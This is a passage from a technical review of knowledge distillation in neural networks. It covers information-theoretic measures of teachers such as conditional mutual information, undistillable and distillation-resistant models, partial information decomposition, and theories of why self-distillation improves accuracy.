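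To estimate how much information a teacher retains about its input, they trained a decoder to reconstruct the image from the teacher's last convolutional layer, counting a lower reconstruction error as more information. They used test accuracy to measure information about the class. By these measures, information about the input rose and then fell during training, while information about the class kept rising. Students of teachers taken from halfway through training also retained more information about the input than students of fully trained teachers.

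Their method for choosing a teacher follows from this:

1. Save a checkpoint every ten epochs.
2. Estimate both kinds of information for each checkpoint and put them on a common scale.
3. Use the checkpoint with the largest sum.

This method, which adds estimates of the information about the input and about the class, selected epoch 160 of 200 for WRN-40-2 and epoch 120 for ResNet-110. Students of these checkpoints averaged 70.9% accuracy, against 70.5% for students of fully trained teachers. Stopping at epoch 140 without using the estimates gave 70.8%, so the estimates added almost nothing. The sum also has a weak theoretical basis because it counts information about the class twice, once on its own and once as part of the information about the input.

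Wang and colleagues call their explanation partial and note that the method doesn't take the student into account. In their results, epoch 160 of the WRN-40-2 teacher was the best choice for WRN-40-1, but MobileNet-v2 did better with epoch 100. A property of the teacher alone can't explain why different students need different checkpoints.

*Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (2024) offers another explanation, in which the order of learning matters more than the amount of information. It studies an artificial task whose answer depends on a combination of several input variables. For a short time in the middle of training, the teacher's outputs correlate with individual variables, but by the end of training these correlations have disappeared. A student needs fewer examples to learn these simple correlations, which then help it find the full combination.

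### Can a teacher be too large for its student?

Larger teachers are usually more accurate, but a small student may learn less from them, a problem researchers call the capacity gap. Medina and colleagues link this to the same loss of detail. They plotted five similar CIFAR-100 classes (baby, boy, girl, man and woman) and found that larger networks separated them more sharply. Their outputs are close to hard labels, so they contain less information about which classes are alike.

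This can't be the whole explanation. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) notes that the gap also appears when a language model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning. Written text works like a series of hard labels, so the student never sees the teacher's probabilities. A small student may be unable to imitate a very capable teacher.

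*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) also finds that making a teacher more capable eventually harms the student. In its experiments on language models, the teacher's size and amount of training data affected the student only through the teacher's cross-entropy. That cross-entropy, together with the student's size and amount of training data, was enough to predict the student's performance, without any measure of what the teacher's outputs reveal about individual inputs.

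Two other results from 2025 suggest that such a measure is still worth having for image classifiers. *ReMem* (2025) treats the success of distillation as a function of the teacher's performance, the mutual information between its outputs and the input, and unknown factors. Chhabra and colleagues tested teachers trained with Label Smoothing++, their method that learns a label for each class. These were the best teachers in their comparison, so smoothing doesn't have to harm a teacher if it preserves the relations between classes. Replacing the teacher's outputs with its learned label for each class, which is the same for every image in the class, worked less well than using real teachers. This suggests that the information in a teacher's outputs about individual images also has some value.

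### How reliable are the estimates of information?

The half-trained teachers show that a teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to how much a student can learn from it. It is much harder to show that information about the input explains the difference, because this quantity is infinite or constant in many ordinary networks, as the dispute over compression showed.

A trained network normally computes its logits without randomness. Two different photographs almost never get exactly the same logits, so someone who knew the logits precisely could tell which photograph produced them. For Müller and colleagues' 600 images, the logits would hold the full 9.2 bits, with or without smoothing. In this strict sense, smoothing removes information only if it makes the logits of different images exactly equal.

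Researchers get smaller estimates by adding noise or limiting how the information can be read out, so the result depends on the noise or limit they choose. Müller and colleagues add noise by shifting and flipping the images. Suppose that, within a class, the images' average values of d follow a bell curve three times as wide as this noise. The information beyond the class is then ½ log₂(1 + 3²), or 1.66 bits. If stronger shifts doubled the noise, the estimate would fall to 0.85 bits, even though the network and its labels for the original images hadn't changed.

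The method also uses only one difference between two logits, so it would not capture an aeroplane's resemblance to a bird. The estimate would stay the same if all the logits shrank to a tenth of their size, although this would greatly change the probabilities from which a student learns.

Wang and colleagues' decoder might also miss information that a better one would recover. Its score improves when it reproduces the colour of the sky, which may be of no use to a student. Its input is a hidden layer of the teacher, while the student receives only the teacher's final probabilities.

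Both methods can still detect real changes in a network, and both show that some detail becomes harder to recover late in training. But neither group varied this detail while keeping the teacher's accuracy and softness fixed, so their results don't show that losing it harms the student. Conditional mutual information, as a measure of a teacher, uses a single label drawn from the teacher's output. The draw is itself random, so no noise has to be added.

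## How can the useful information in a teacher be measured and increased?

Ye and colleagues argue that dark knowledge is the information a teacher's output gives about a photograph beyond its class. They measure it with the conditional mutual information I(X;Ŷ|Y) and train teachers to increase it. If they are right, raising this quantity should improve students even when doing so makes the teacher less accurate.

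### What does conditional mutual information measure?

Let qₓ be the teacher's output for photograph x, and let q̄_y be its average output over all photographs of class y. Mutual information is symmetric, so

I(X;Ŷ|Y) = H(Ŷ|Y) − H(Ŷ|X,Y)

A label drawn for a random photograph of class y has the distribution q̄_y, so the first term is the average of H(q̄_y). Once the photograph is fixed, the draw has the distribution qₓ, so the second term is the average of H(qₓ). The average of Σₖ qₓ(k) log₂(1/q̄_y(k)) over a class is also H(q̄_y), because averaging turns qₓ into q̄_y. Subtracting the two terms therefore gives

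I(X;Ŷ|Y) = average of D(qₓ‖q̄_y)

This is how far a typical output lies from its class average.

Suppose a class has two photographs, one of a plain car and one of a car that looks like a lorry. The teacher's probabilities are (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) for the first and (0.70, 0.29, 0.01) for the second. Their average is (0.84, 0.15, 0.01), and their divergences from it are 0.179 and 0.092 bits. The conditional mutual information is the mean of these divergences, 0.135 bits.

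The quantity measures how much outputs vary within a class, whatever the cause, so mistakes can raise it much further. If the teacher confidently misclassifies the second car as a lorry, with output (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), the quantity rises to 0.91 bits. Meaningless variation counts as well. In the earlier example, half of all cars looked faintly like lorries and half like carrots, which gave 0.053 bits. A teacher that assigned the same two outputs according to whether the first pixel had an even value would also score 0.053 bits, but its students would learn nothing useful from the difference.

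### How do Ye and colleagues increase it?

Their teachers maximise

average of ln qₓ(y) + λ I(X;Ŷ|Y)

where the first term rewards probability on the correct class and λ sets the weight of the second. This is awkward to optimise directly, because each class average depends on the outputs for all photographs in the class. Ye and colleagues use a shortcut:

1. Take a teacher that has already trained on hard labels.
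2. Compute its average output for each class over the training set.
3. Freeze those averages and continue training for 20 epochs on CIFAR-100 or 10 on ImageNet, rewarding outputs that diverge from them.

Freezing the averages changes the objective slightly. If r_y is the frozen average, the average divergence from it is

I(X;Ŷ|Y) + average of D(q̄_y‖r_y)

Training could therefore raise the reward by moving all of a class's outputs in the same direction, without spreading them out. But the reported values of I(X;Ŷ|Y) rose substantially. The table shows six of the 14 teacher-student pairs. In each cell, the first number is for the ordinary teacher and the second is for the retrained one. The information was measured on the training images, in natural-log units. The students learned by ordinary distillation.

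| Data | Teacher and student | Teacher's accuracy | Information beyond the class | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56, ResNet-20 | 72.34%, 72.09% | 0.158, 0.443 | 70.66%, 70.84% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-40-2, WRN-40-1 | 75.61%, 75.21% | 0.026, 0.195 | 73.54%, 74.53% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-32×4, ShuffleNet-v2 | 79.41%, 78.70% | 0.006, 0.059 | 74.45%, 76.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, MobileNet-v2 | 79.34%, 78.45% | 0.009, 0.107 | 67.35%, 70.23% |
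| ImageNet | ResNet-34, ResNet-18 | 73.31%, 71.62% | 0.720, 0.865 | 71.03%, 71.54% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, MobileNet-v2 | 76.13%, 74.94% | 0.600, 0.715 | 70.50%, 71.10% |

Every retrained teacher became less accurate, but every student improved. On CIFAR-100, students gained an average of 0.5 points when teacher and student came from the same family of networks and 1.8 points when they came from different families. Ye and colleagues also tried ten other distillation methods, many of which match hidden layers, and the retrained teachers produced better students in every comparison on CIFAR-100.

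These gains may be smaller than they appear. Ye and colleagues mark only a few of the CIFAR-100 scores for students of ordinary teachers as their own reproductions, so most seem to come from earlier papers. They also chose λ separately for each teacher, apparently based on how well its students did. Morad and colleagues found little gain when they tested teachers of this kind.

The advantage was much larger when the student had little data. A ResNet-20 student trained on 5% of the CIFAR-100 training images reached 52.3% accuracy with an ordinary ResNet-56 teacher and 58.0% with a retrained one. The difference was 3.6 points with 10% of the images and 0.15 points with 75%. Variation in the labels may matter most when there are too few images for the student to learn from them alone which classes are alike.

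Ye and colleagues also repeated the missing-digit experiment in a harder form, removing five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes from the student's training set. Students of ordinary teachers never recognised the missing classes, while a student of a retrained teacher reached up to 84% accuracy on one of them. With five classes missing from CIFAR-100, retraining the teacher raised the student's accuracy on those classes from 0.2% to 25.6% and barely changed it on the others.

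The ordinary teacher's labels may have held information about the missing classes despite the score of zero. In Hinton and colleagues' version of the experiment, most of the student's errors on the missing 3s came from a low bias for that digit. The retrained teachers put more probability on wrong classes, which would both raise the student's bias for missing classes and teach it what they look like. A test that corrected the bias for both students would separate these effects.

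### Is this quantity the cause of the gain?

A teacher with more of it is not always better. Ye and colleagues varied λ for the ResNet-56 teacher and averaged five runs for each value:

| λ | Information beyond the class | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.160 | 70.62% |
| 0.005 | 0.305 | 70.67% |
| 0.05 | 0.405 | 70.78% |
| 0.15 | 0.443 | 70.84% |
| 0.25 | 0.442 | 70.66% |

Almost tripling the quantity improved the student by 0.2 points. Raising λ from 0.15 to 0.25 left the quantity unchanged but removed most of the gain, because the teacher gave the correct class less probability.

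ImageNet teachers that stopped training early also had more information beyond the class than the retrained ones. A ResNet-34 stopped after 50 epochs scored 0.996, compared with 0.865 for the retrained network, but its student reached 71.3% accuracy, compared with 71.5% for the retrained network's student. The teacher stopped early was also less accurate itself, at 68.7%, and mistakes raise this score without helping a student. Ye and colleagues conclude that a good teacher needs both a high probability for the correct class and high conditional mutual information. That is plausible, but they give no rule for weighing one against the other, so finding the right balance requires training students.

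They offer the same explanation for the capacity gap. Larger ordinary teachers gave the correct class more probability but had less information beyond the class, and a ResNet-8 student got worse once its teacher was larger than ResNet-56. With retrained teachers, the student kept improving as the teacher grew. This is evidence that the gap doesn't come only from the small student's inability to imitate a large network.

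Two experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that the retrained teachers' advantage does not come simply from softer outputs. In the first, they tried teacher temperatures from 1 to 8 with student temperatures of 1, 2 and 4 on three pairs of networks, and the retrained teacher produced the better student in every case. In the second, they compared their method with training the teacher using label smoothing or an entropy reward. Both alternatives made the outputs softer but less varied within each class, and their students did worse. The retrained teachers' outputs had no more entropy than those of ordinary teachers.

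Conditional mutual information is the entropy of the class average minus the average entropy of the outputs. This last result therefore implies, though they don't discuss it, that the class averages became more even, since conditional mutual information rose without the outputs getting softer. On average, the labels for images of cars must then give more probability to wrong classes, even though the individual labels are no softer. Some of the added variation may therefore be close to outright error, which fits the teachers' lower accuracy.

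Heat maps give a rough idea of what else has changed. In photographs of toy terriers, the ordinary ImageNet teacher's features responded mostly to the dog's head, while the retrained teacher's also responded to the legs and some of the surroundings. Legs may help a student tell breeds apart, but it is less clear why the surroundings would.

A test on artificial data links the method to the idea that a teacher helps by estimating the Bayes class probabilities. The data had ten overlapping classes with known true probabilities, and retraining brought the teacher's outputs closer to those probabilities. In the hardest setting, the distance fell from 14.4 to 13.3 and the student's accuracy rose from 56.3% to 57.0%. When the classes overlapped least, accuracy rose by only 0.03 points. The outputs of ordinary teachers probably vary too little because the teachers have fitted their hard labels too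 closely. On this view, the correct amount of variation is the amount in the true probabilities, and a teacher's outputs can also vary too much.

### Does temperature work by raising this quantity?

Ye and colleagues claim that temperature is a crude way of raising conditional mutual information. At a very low temperature, an accurate teacher's outputs become hard labels, and at a very high one they become uniform. Either way, every car gets the same label, so the quantity is zero at both extremes and peaks somewhere between. For the cars that look faintly like lorries or carrots, the values are:

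| Temperature | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information beyond the class, in bits | 0.009 | 0.053 | 0.056 | 0.025 | 0.008 |

In one of their three pairs on CIFAR-100, the quantity and the student's accuracy both peaked at a temperature of 2, and they report a similar match for the other two. But two curves that both rise and fall can easily peak close together without one causing the other. In a counterexample from Hinton and colleagues' digit experiments, the larger students did about equally well at every temperature above 8, although the quantity must fall towards zero as the temperature rises.

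The likely reason is that I(X;Ŷ|Y) describes a single draw from the output, whereas the student is trained on the full list of probabilities. A higher temperature makes single draws less informative, but the student can still recover the gaps between logits from the full list. I(X;Ŷ|Y) is therefore better suited to comparing teachers at the same temperature than to explaining the effect of temperature.

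### What happens when a teacher has less of it?

If a student learns from variation within classes, removing that variation should make a teacher useless to copy. Companies might want this to stop competitors from copying their models. *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information* (2025), by three of the same researchers, calls a teacher undistillable if no distillation method produces a student that beats one trained with label smoothing and without a teacher.

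A copier can choose any temperature, so it isn't enough to lower the quantity at τ = 1. In an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, it peaked at temperatures between about 1.3 and 4 for the three classes examined. The new objective therefore penalises the worst case. Writing Ŷ^γ for a label drawn from the output at temperature τ = 1/γ, the network minimises

average cross-entropy + λ Σ_y P(y) max_γ I(X;Ŷ^γ|Y=y)

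The maximum is difficult to compute, so the method takes N values of γ and replaces it with

(1/ω) ln[(1/N) Σᵢ exp(ω Iᵢ)]

where Iᵢ is the information at the i-th value. For a large ω, the biggest Iᵢ dominates the sum. Training alternates between updating the class averages and updating the network. Holding the averages fixed is safer here than in the method for increasing the quantity. The average divergence from any fixed distribution is at least as large as the information itself, so pushing the divergence down pushes down an upper limit on the information.

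The researchers then attacked the protected teachers with seven distillation methods. In the table, "smoothing alone" is a student trained without a teacher, and the last two columns give the accuracy, in per cent, of the best student from the seven methods.

| Data | Teacher and student | Smoothing alone | Taught by smoothed teacher | Taught by protected teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16, VGG-11 | 71.94 | 72.00 | 71.87 |
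| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16, ShuffleNet-v2 | 72.65 | 73.52 | 72.53 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, VGG-11 | 71.94 | 71.99 | 71.86 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ResNet-18 | 78.76 | 79.37 | 78.64 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet-34, ResNet-18 | 63.56 | 64.23 | 63.28 |
| TinyImageNet | ResNet-50, ShuffleNet-v2 | 60.61 | 60.93 | 60.58 |

Students of the protected teachers did worse than students of smoothed teachers on all six pairs, by 0.1 to 1.0 points. They also did slightly worse than students trained with smoothing alone, both on those six pairs and on two ImageNet pairs. But the main comparison leaves out teachers with no protection at all, so it does not show how much the defence hurts someone who copies the teacher.

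Whether a teacher counts as "undistillable" depends on very small margins. For the baseline, the researchers tried 13 smoothing weights and chose one that did better than every distilled student, so the result partly reflects that choice. For ResNet-50 and VGG-11, they compared the two kinds of student on five random seeds. The student trained with smoothing alone did better each time, by an average of 0.18 points, so the order is consistent at least for this pair.

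Protection raised the teachers' accuracy. In one comparison on CIFAR-100, all ten networks improved, by between 0.05 and 1.3 points, and on ImageNet ResNet-34 improved from 73.3% to 73.7%. (For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, one table gives a gain of 0.9 points and another 0.1.) The protected ResNet-50 was also less confident than an ordinary one, with an average output entropy of 0.102 compared with 0.064. Its outputs were softer but varied less within each class, so softness and variation can change in opposite directions.

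### Does the same defence work for language models?

A language model is a classifier whose classes are the possible next tokens (pieces of text), so the same quantity applies to it in principle. *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the teacher unchanged and multiplies its logits by a matrix before releasing them. The matrix is trained with two losses. One keeps the correct token probable. The other encourages the gradients that a stand-in student would get from the altered logits to point in a different direction from those it would get from the original logits. By the end of training, the two sets of gradients were about 100 degrees apart.

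The teacher in the table is Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, and the students are smaller models from the same series. The figures are percentage accuracies for ordinary distillation.

| Task | Student's size (parameters) | Correct answers only | Original logits | Altered logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 3 billion | 68.4 | 73.1 | 71.7 |
| School maths | 1.5 billion | 58.8 | 62.9 | 58.5 |
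| Harder maths | 3 billion | 49.4 | 50.8 | 44.0 |
| Harder maths | 1.5 billion | 31.8 | 33.2 | 29.4 |
| General knowledge | 3 billion | 59.9 | 60.5 | 58.9 |

The students got worse, and most ended up below the level they would have reached from the correct answers alone. The larger student, however, kept much of its gain on school maths. The defence also lowered the teacher's own accuracy on the harder maths problems, from 53.8% to 50.4%.

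These results probably have little to do with conditional mutual information. Fang and colleagues never measure it, and they acknowledge that they haven't proved that their gradient loss reduces it. They do prove that multiplying the logits by a matrix cannot increase the information in them. But their matrix is the identity plus a small correction, and such a matrix is almost always invertible. The original logits can then be recovered from the altered ones, so the information stays the same.

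The students' scores suggest that the defence misleads students rather than just removing information. As Fang and colleagues note, if a teacher's output contained nothing beyond the correct token, distillation would be the same as training on the correct answers. Removing information should therefore lower a student's score to roughly what that training would give, and students that score well below this have probably been misled. Some of these students also repeated their final answer endlessly. The defence resembles the one by Ullah and Khojasteh, which chose the teacher's probabilities to do as much harm as possible.

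### Why can compression suit a classifier but not a teacher?

The experiments on images fit together in a simple way. Teachers that gained information beyond the class became less accurate and taught better. Teachers that lost it became more accurate, and copying them had no advantage over label smoothing. The identity from the beginning of the report helps to explain the pattern:

I(X;Ŷ) = I(Y;Ŷ) + I(X;Ŷ|Y)

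Kudo's theorem concerns a network that fits its smoothed labels perfectly, for which the last term is zero. Such a network compresses efficiently for its own task, since Ŷ keeps only information about the class. But a student needs the teacher to provide information that the labels don't. If the teacher outputs (0.933, 0.033, 0.033) for every car, it has only reproduced the smoothed label, and distillation from it at τ = 1 is exactly label smoothing.

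This matches what Müller and colleagues found on CIFAR-10, where students of smoothed teachers did no better than students trained directly on smoothed labels. It also explains how the last term can be called both "redundant" and "contextual". The information is redundant for a classifier that only has to name the class, but it may be useful to a student that is still learning which features cars share with lorries.

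However, the identity gives no reason to prefer a hard-label teacher, because a network that fits hard labels perfectly also has no information beyond the class. The two kinds of teacher differ only because real networks don't fit their labels perfectly, and hard labels leave them freer to place some cars nearer to the lorries. The identity also doesn't distinguish real resemblance from mistakes or accidents of the pixels. Since smoothed networks don't fit their labels perfectly either, it is unsurprising that Shen and colleagues' smoothed teachers could still produce good students.

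Less variation in the training examples themselves can sometimes help. *Going Beyond Feature Similarity* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) improved the small synthetic training sets that dataset distillation produces by lowering a similar quantity, computed from a network's internal features. With ten images per class, this raised one method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.9% to 52.9%. A student with only ten pictures of cars may learn more from typical ones than from unusual ones.

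### How much of a teacher's information does the student share?

Conditional mutual information depends only on the teacher, but the same teacher can help one student far more than another. Retraining the WRN-40-2 teacher improved its students by 0.5 to 1.6 points, depending on their architecture. Other measures compare the teacher with the student.

The simplest is the mutual information between a hidden layer T of the teacher and a hidden layer S of the student. Ahn and colleagues introduced a way to maximise it in 2019, called variational information distillation. Since I(T;S) = H(T) − H(T|S) and the teacher doesn't change, the student needs to make T as predictable from S as possible. A small extra network μ guesses the teacher's layer from the student's, and the loss is

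H(h,q) + λ Σ_c [ln σ_c + (T_c − μ_c(S))² / (2σ_c²)]

averaged over the training images. The sum runs over the numbers in the teacher's layer, which share one value of σ within each channel. The method treats the errors of the guess as a bell curve of width σ_c and learns that width too. A large σ_c makes errors in a channel cheap but adds to the loss through ln σ_c, so the student puts less effort into channels that it cannot predict.

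A student that predicts its teacher's layer well may be copying details that have nothing to do with the class. *Quantifying Knowledge Distillation Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Dissanayake, Hamman and colleagues, 2024) shows this with examples built from single bits. Suppose one photograph in five shows a lorry, and the student has to identify those photographs. Half the photographs have a blue sky, independently of whether they show a lorry. The teacher's layer records both facts, but the student can store only one bit.

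- If the student records whether there is a lorry, it shares 0.72 bits with the teacher, the entropy of a one-in-five event.
- If it records whether the sky is blue, it shares 1 bit.

Maximising I(T;S) therefore makes the student copy the sky, which is useless for its task. Dissanayake and colleagues prove more generally that if a teacher's layer consists of a relevant and an irrelevant part, and the student can hold only as much as the larger one, maximising mutual information makes the student copy whichever part has more entropy.

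Their alternative divides up the information that T and S jointly hold about the label Y:

- **Unique information** is available from only one of the two layers. The teacher's unique information is what the student still has to learn.
- **Redundant information** is available from either layer alone. They take this as the amount that the student has already acquired.
- **Synergistic information** is available only from both layers together.

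This scheme is called partial information decomposition. The parts satisfy

I(Y;T,S) = unique to T + unique to S + redundant + synergistic

I(Y;T) = unique to T + redundant

I(Y;S) = unique to S + redundant

Three equations can't determine four unknowns, so one part must be defined separately. Dissanayake and colleagues use an existing definition of the teacher's unique information. It is the smallest value of I(Y;T|S) among all joint distributions of Y, T and S that leave the joint distributions of (Y, T) and (Y, S) unchanged.

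In the lorry example, a student that records the lorry has 0.72 bits of redundant information, and one that records the sky has none. Maximising redundant information therefore selects the right bit.

They don't use I(Y;T|S) itself because it includes synergy, which is information about the label that the two layers provide only in combination. Suppose the label is the result of a fair coin toss, the student's layer records a second, independent toss, and the teacher's layer records only whether the two results differ. Neither layer alone reveals anything about the label, but together they determine it, so I(Y;T|S) is 1 bit. That would suggest that the teacher has something to pass on, although its layer alone is no help in predicting the label. The decomposition counts this bit as synergy and gives zero for both unique and redundant information.

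### Does filtering out irrelevant information help?

Dissanayake and colleagues turned the idea into a training method. A small filter learns to extract whatever predicts the class from the teacher's layer, while staying close to what the student can already reproduce. The student then learns to match the filter's output instead of the whole layer. This maximises a lower bound on redundant information if the remaining error in the student's estimate is independent of the class, given that estimate. They did not test how well this assumption holds.

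They compared the method with variational information distillation, using both trained teachers and untrained ones with random weights. The CIFAR-100 students were trained on 100 images per class, a fifth as many as the trained teacher. For the bird photographs in CUB, the trained teacher had been trained on ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-100, trained teacher | CIFAR-100, untrained | CUB, trained teacher | CUB, untrained |
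|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 43% | 43% | 36% | 36% |
| Variational information distillation | 67% | 20% | 70% | 11% |
| Filtered version | 50% | 41% | 65% | 33% |

With an untrained teacher, copying the whole layer severely harmed the students, and the filter prevented nearly all of the damage. But few people would distil from an untrained network. With a trained teacher, copying the whole layer beat the filter by 17 points on CIFAR-100 and 5 points on CUB. The two methods did equally well on CIFAR-10, where the students had the full training set.

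One possible reason is that the filter removes dark knowledge. The decomposition covers only information about the hard label Y. A teacher's knowledge of which cars resemble lorries is information about the photograph beyond its class, so the decomposition leaves it out. Ye and colleagues train teachers to have more of this information. The experiments don't show whether removing it explains the 17 points, because the two methods also differ in how they match layers.

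Estimation is another weak point, because hidden layers contain thousands of numbers, far too many for the decomposition to handle directly. For CIFAR-100, Dissanayake and colleagues compressed each layer to five numbers and sorted the results into three clusters. Three clusters can carry at most 1.58 bits about the label, while identifying one of 100 equally common classes takes 6.64 bits, so clustering discards most of a good teacher's information about the class before the measurement begins. For CIFAR-10 they used ten clusters, and for CUB they could not compute the decomposition.

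Coarse clusters may also explain why the untrained teachers seemed to contain almost no information about the class. A network with random weights still responds differently to different photographs, and a good enough decoder could often recover the class from its hidden layers. But the information is in a form that is hard for the student to use, and neither mutual information nor its decomposition measures that difficulty.

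## How can a model improve by learning from its own predictions?

In self-distillation, the teacher and student have the same architecture and training data, and usually differ only in their random seeds. Yet the student often classifies new images more accurately than the teacher.

The data processing inequality makes the difficulty exact. Let W be the true rule that links images to classes, S the training set and T the teacher's labels. T depends only on S and on random numbers that have nothing to do with W, so

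I(W; S,T) = I(W; S)

Adding the teacher's labels to the training set therefore adds no information about the rule.

However, the inequality limits information, not accuracy. A classifier that calls every cat a dog and every dog a cat is always wrong, but its output contains full information about the class, and swapping the two names makes it perfect. The inequality also limits the student relative to the training set S, not relative to the teacher, so a student can use information in S that the teacher's training left unused. An explanation of self-distillation has to identify what the teacher left unused and show how the teacher's labels make it easier to learn.

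### How often do students beat identical teachers?

In 2018 Furlanello and colleagues trained "born-again" students on the outputs of four DenseNets at a temperature of 1. All four students beat their teachers on CIFAR-100, by 1.0 points on average. Adding the hard labels to the student's training reduced the average gain to 0.6 points, and shuffling the teacher's probabilities for the wrong classes reduced it to 0.4. On CIFAR-10, five of eight students beat their teachers and three did slightly worse.

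Some of this is due to chance. Each DenseNet taught two students that differed only in their random seeds. For the smallest network, whose own error rate was 18.25%, the students' error rates were 16.95% and 17.61%, so about half of the larger gain could be due to chance. For the other three networks, the two students' error rates differed by only about 0.1 percentage points.

Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, point out that several later demonstrations used weak teachers. One self-distilled ResNet-50 reached 81.3% on CIFAR-10, while their own ResNet-18 reached 95.6% with ordinary training. Better training of the teacher could have removed the gain, so they repeated the experiment with stronger teachers:

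| Data | Network | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.56% | 95.84% |
| CIFAR-10, more varied image alterations | ResNet-18 | 97.16% | 97.40% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 94.39% | 94.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 76.30% | 77.73% |
| CIFAR-100, more varied image alterations | ResNet-18 | 78.22% | 80.71% |

The gains persisted, though they were small on CIFAR-10. In their multi-round experiments, Pham and colleagues kept the model with the highest test accuracy from each round, which makes the scores somewhat optimistic.

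### Does self-distillation strengthen regularisation?

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, gave the first detailed theory. It covers models that predict numbers under a penalty on complicated functions, and ridge regression, which penalises large weights, is a simple case. In suitable coordinates, the labels split into independent components. A component has strength d if the inputs vary strongly along it, and fitting with penalty c multiplies it by

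d / (c + d)

A student that trains on these predictions multiplies each component by the same kind of factor again, so the weak components shrink fastest.

Suppose c = 1 and the two components have strengths 9 and 1, so their factors are 0.9 and 0.5. Their true values are 1 and 0, but noise has changed the weak component's label to 0.6.

| | Strong component | Weak component | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
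| Truth | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy labels | 1 | 0.6 | 0.360 |
| Teacher | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.100 |
| First student | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.059 |
| Second student | 0.729 | 0.075 | 0.079 |
| Third student | 0.656 | 0.038 | 0.120 |

The first student removes more noise than signal. After that, the loss of signal dominates and the models underfit.

A larger penalty on the teacher wouldn't have worked as well. The best single fit, with c at about 2, has an error of 0.073. A single fit that kept 0.81 of the strong component would also keep 0.32 of the weak one, while two fits keep only 0.25. The student's advantage comes from an assumption that weak components are mostly noise, which is built into the penalty rather than learned from the data. If the signal were in the weak component, self-distillation would increase the error from the first round.

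Mobahi and colleagues fix the allowed training error instead of the penalty. The targets shrink every round, so the penalty grows until a function that is zero everywhere is within the allowed error, and the solution collapses to zero. If the teacher fits its labels exactly, its predictions are the original labels, so another round changes nothing. When the researchers put ResNet and VGG networks through more than ten rounds, test accuracy first rose and then fell, as the theory predicts. Networks that stopped training early, at the same training loss, performed differently on the test set.

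Whether even one round helps depends on the teacher's penalty. With c = 3 in the example above, the teacher's error is 0.085 and the student's is 0.193. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, handle such cases by mixing the two models' predictions:

(1 − ξ) × teacher + ξ × student

They allow ξ to be negative, which moves the prediction away from the student. In the example with c = 3, the best ξ is about −0.63, which lowers the error to 0.066. For ridge regression on large datasets, they prove that the best mixture beats the teacher for almost every choice of the two penalties, even though their students train on new, unlabelled inputs.

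But they also prove that the teacher's outputs and unlabelled inputs aren't enough to find the best ξ, which takes a small set of new labelled examples. So a guaranteed improvement needs new information, even if only enough to show whether to move towards the student or away from it.

### Can predictions average away wrong labels?

Suppose a training set has ten nearly identical photographs of cars, two of them wrongly labelled "lorry". A teacher that treats them all alike predicts 80% car and 20% lorry for each. When these predictions replace the original labels, the two mislabelled photographs get labels that favour "car". The correction comes from the other eight labels, which were already in the training set.

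Dang and colleagues cite two proofs of this kind of benefit, by Das and Sanghavi (2023) and Jeong and Chung (2025), for a simple classifier on top of a frozen network. In this setting, a student trained only on the teacher's soft labels can tolerate more label noise than the teacher and be more accurate.

Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, calculate the effect of such averaging in linear regression with more weights than examples. Each model labels a fresh set of inputs, and the next model trains on those labels. With m weights and n examples, let e = m/n − 1. Each round divides the random error from the original noise by 1 + e. If the signal lies along a direction in which the inputs vary s times as much as in any other, each round divides the signal by only 1 + e/s.

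With s = 25, twice as many weights as examples, and signal and noise both of size 1, their formulas give these errors:

| Rounds of self-training | Error from lost signal | Random error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.037 | 1.037 | 1.074 |
| 1 | 0.142 | 0.553 | 0.695 |
| 2 | 0.308 | 0.308 | 0.616 |
| 3 | 0.527 | 0.183 | 0.710 |

The total falls and then rises, as in the ridge example, although there is no penalty here. The improvement comes from the fresh inputs. Each new set of inputs covers only some of the possible directions, and a model trained on it learns nothing about the rest. Noise is spread over all directions, so part of it is lost each time, while the strong directions appear in every set.

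Born-again networks reuse the original inputs, but if Wu and colleagues' procedure did so, its second model would be identical to the first. New images also carry information, even without labels, because they show the directions in which the data vary most. The theory therefore applies better to self-training on unlabelled data than to self-distillation, which is puzzling because the model improves without new inputs.

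### Does the teacher supply a prior for each example?

In the Bayesian interpretation that Fang and colleagues review, a teacher's label acts as a set of imaginary observations. *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2020) uses a similar interpretation to compare self-distillation with label smoothing. Label smoothing adds the same number of imaginary observations for every class and every image, while a teacher adds different numbers for each image, based on what it learned from similar images.

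A prior should normally come from outside the data, but this one comes from the same training set, so each image's own label influences the result twice. The prior is useful because it contains information from other images. Zhang and Sabuncu give the example of near-duplicate images with different labels, where each image's label is evidence about the other image.

To test whether the differences between images matter, they gave self-distillation and label smoothing the same average softness, with about 0.85 probability on the correct class. Self-distillation beat label smoothing in every experiment on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and the bird photographs in CUB, averaged over five runs. They also tried a method with no separate teacher, which ranks the images in each batch by the network's recent confidence and smooths the labels of lower-confidence images more. This method gives all wrong classes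 equal probability, but it still beat label smoothing in all but one experiment. Varying the softness from image to image therefore seems to help even without any ranking of the wrong classes. None of the methods was tuned, so better settings could change the differences.

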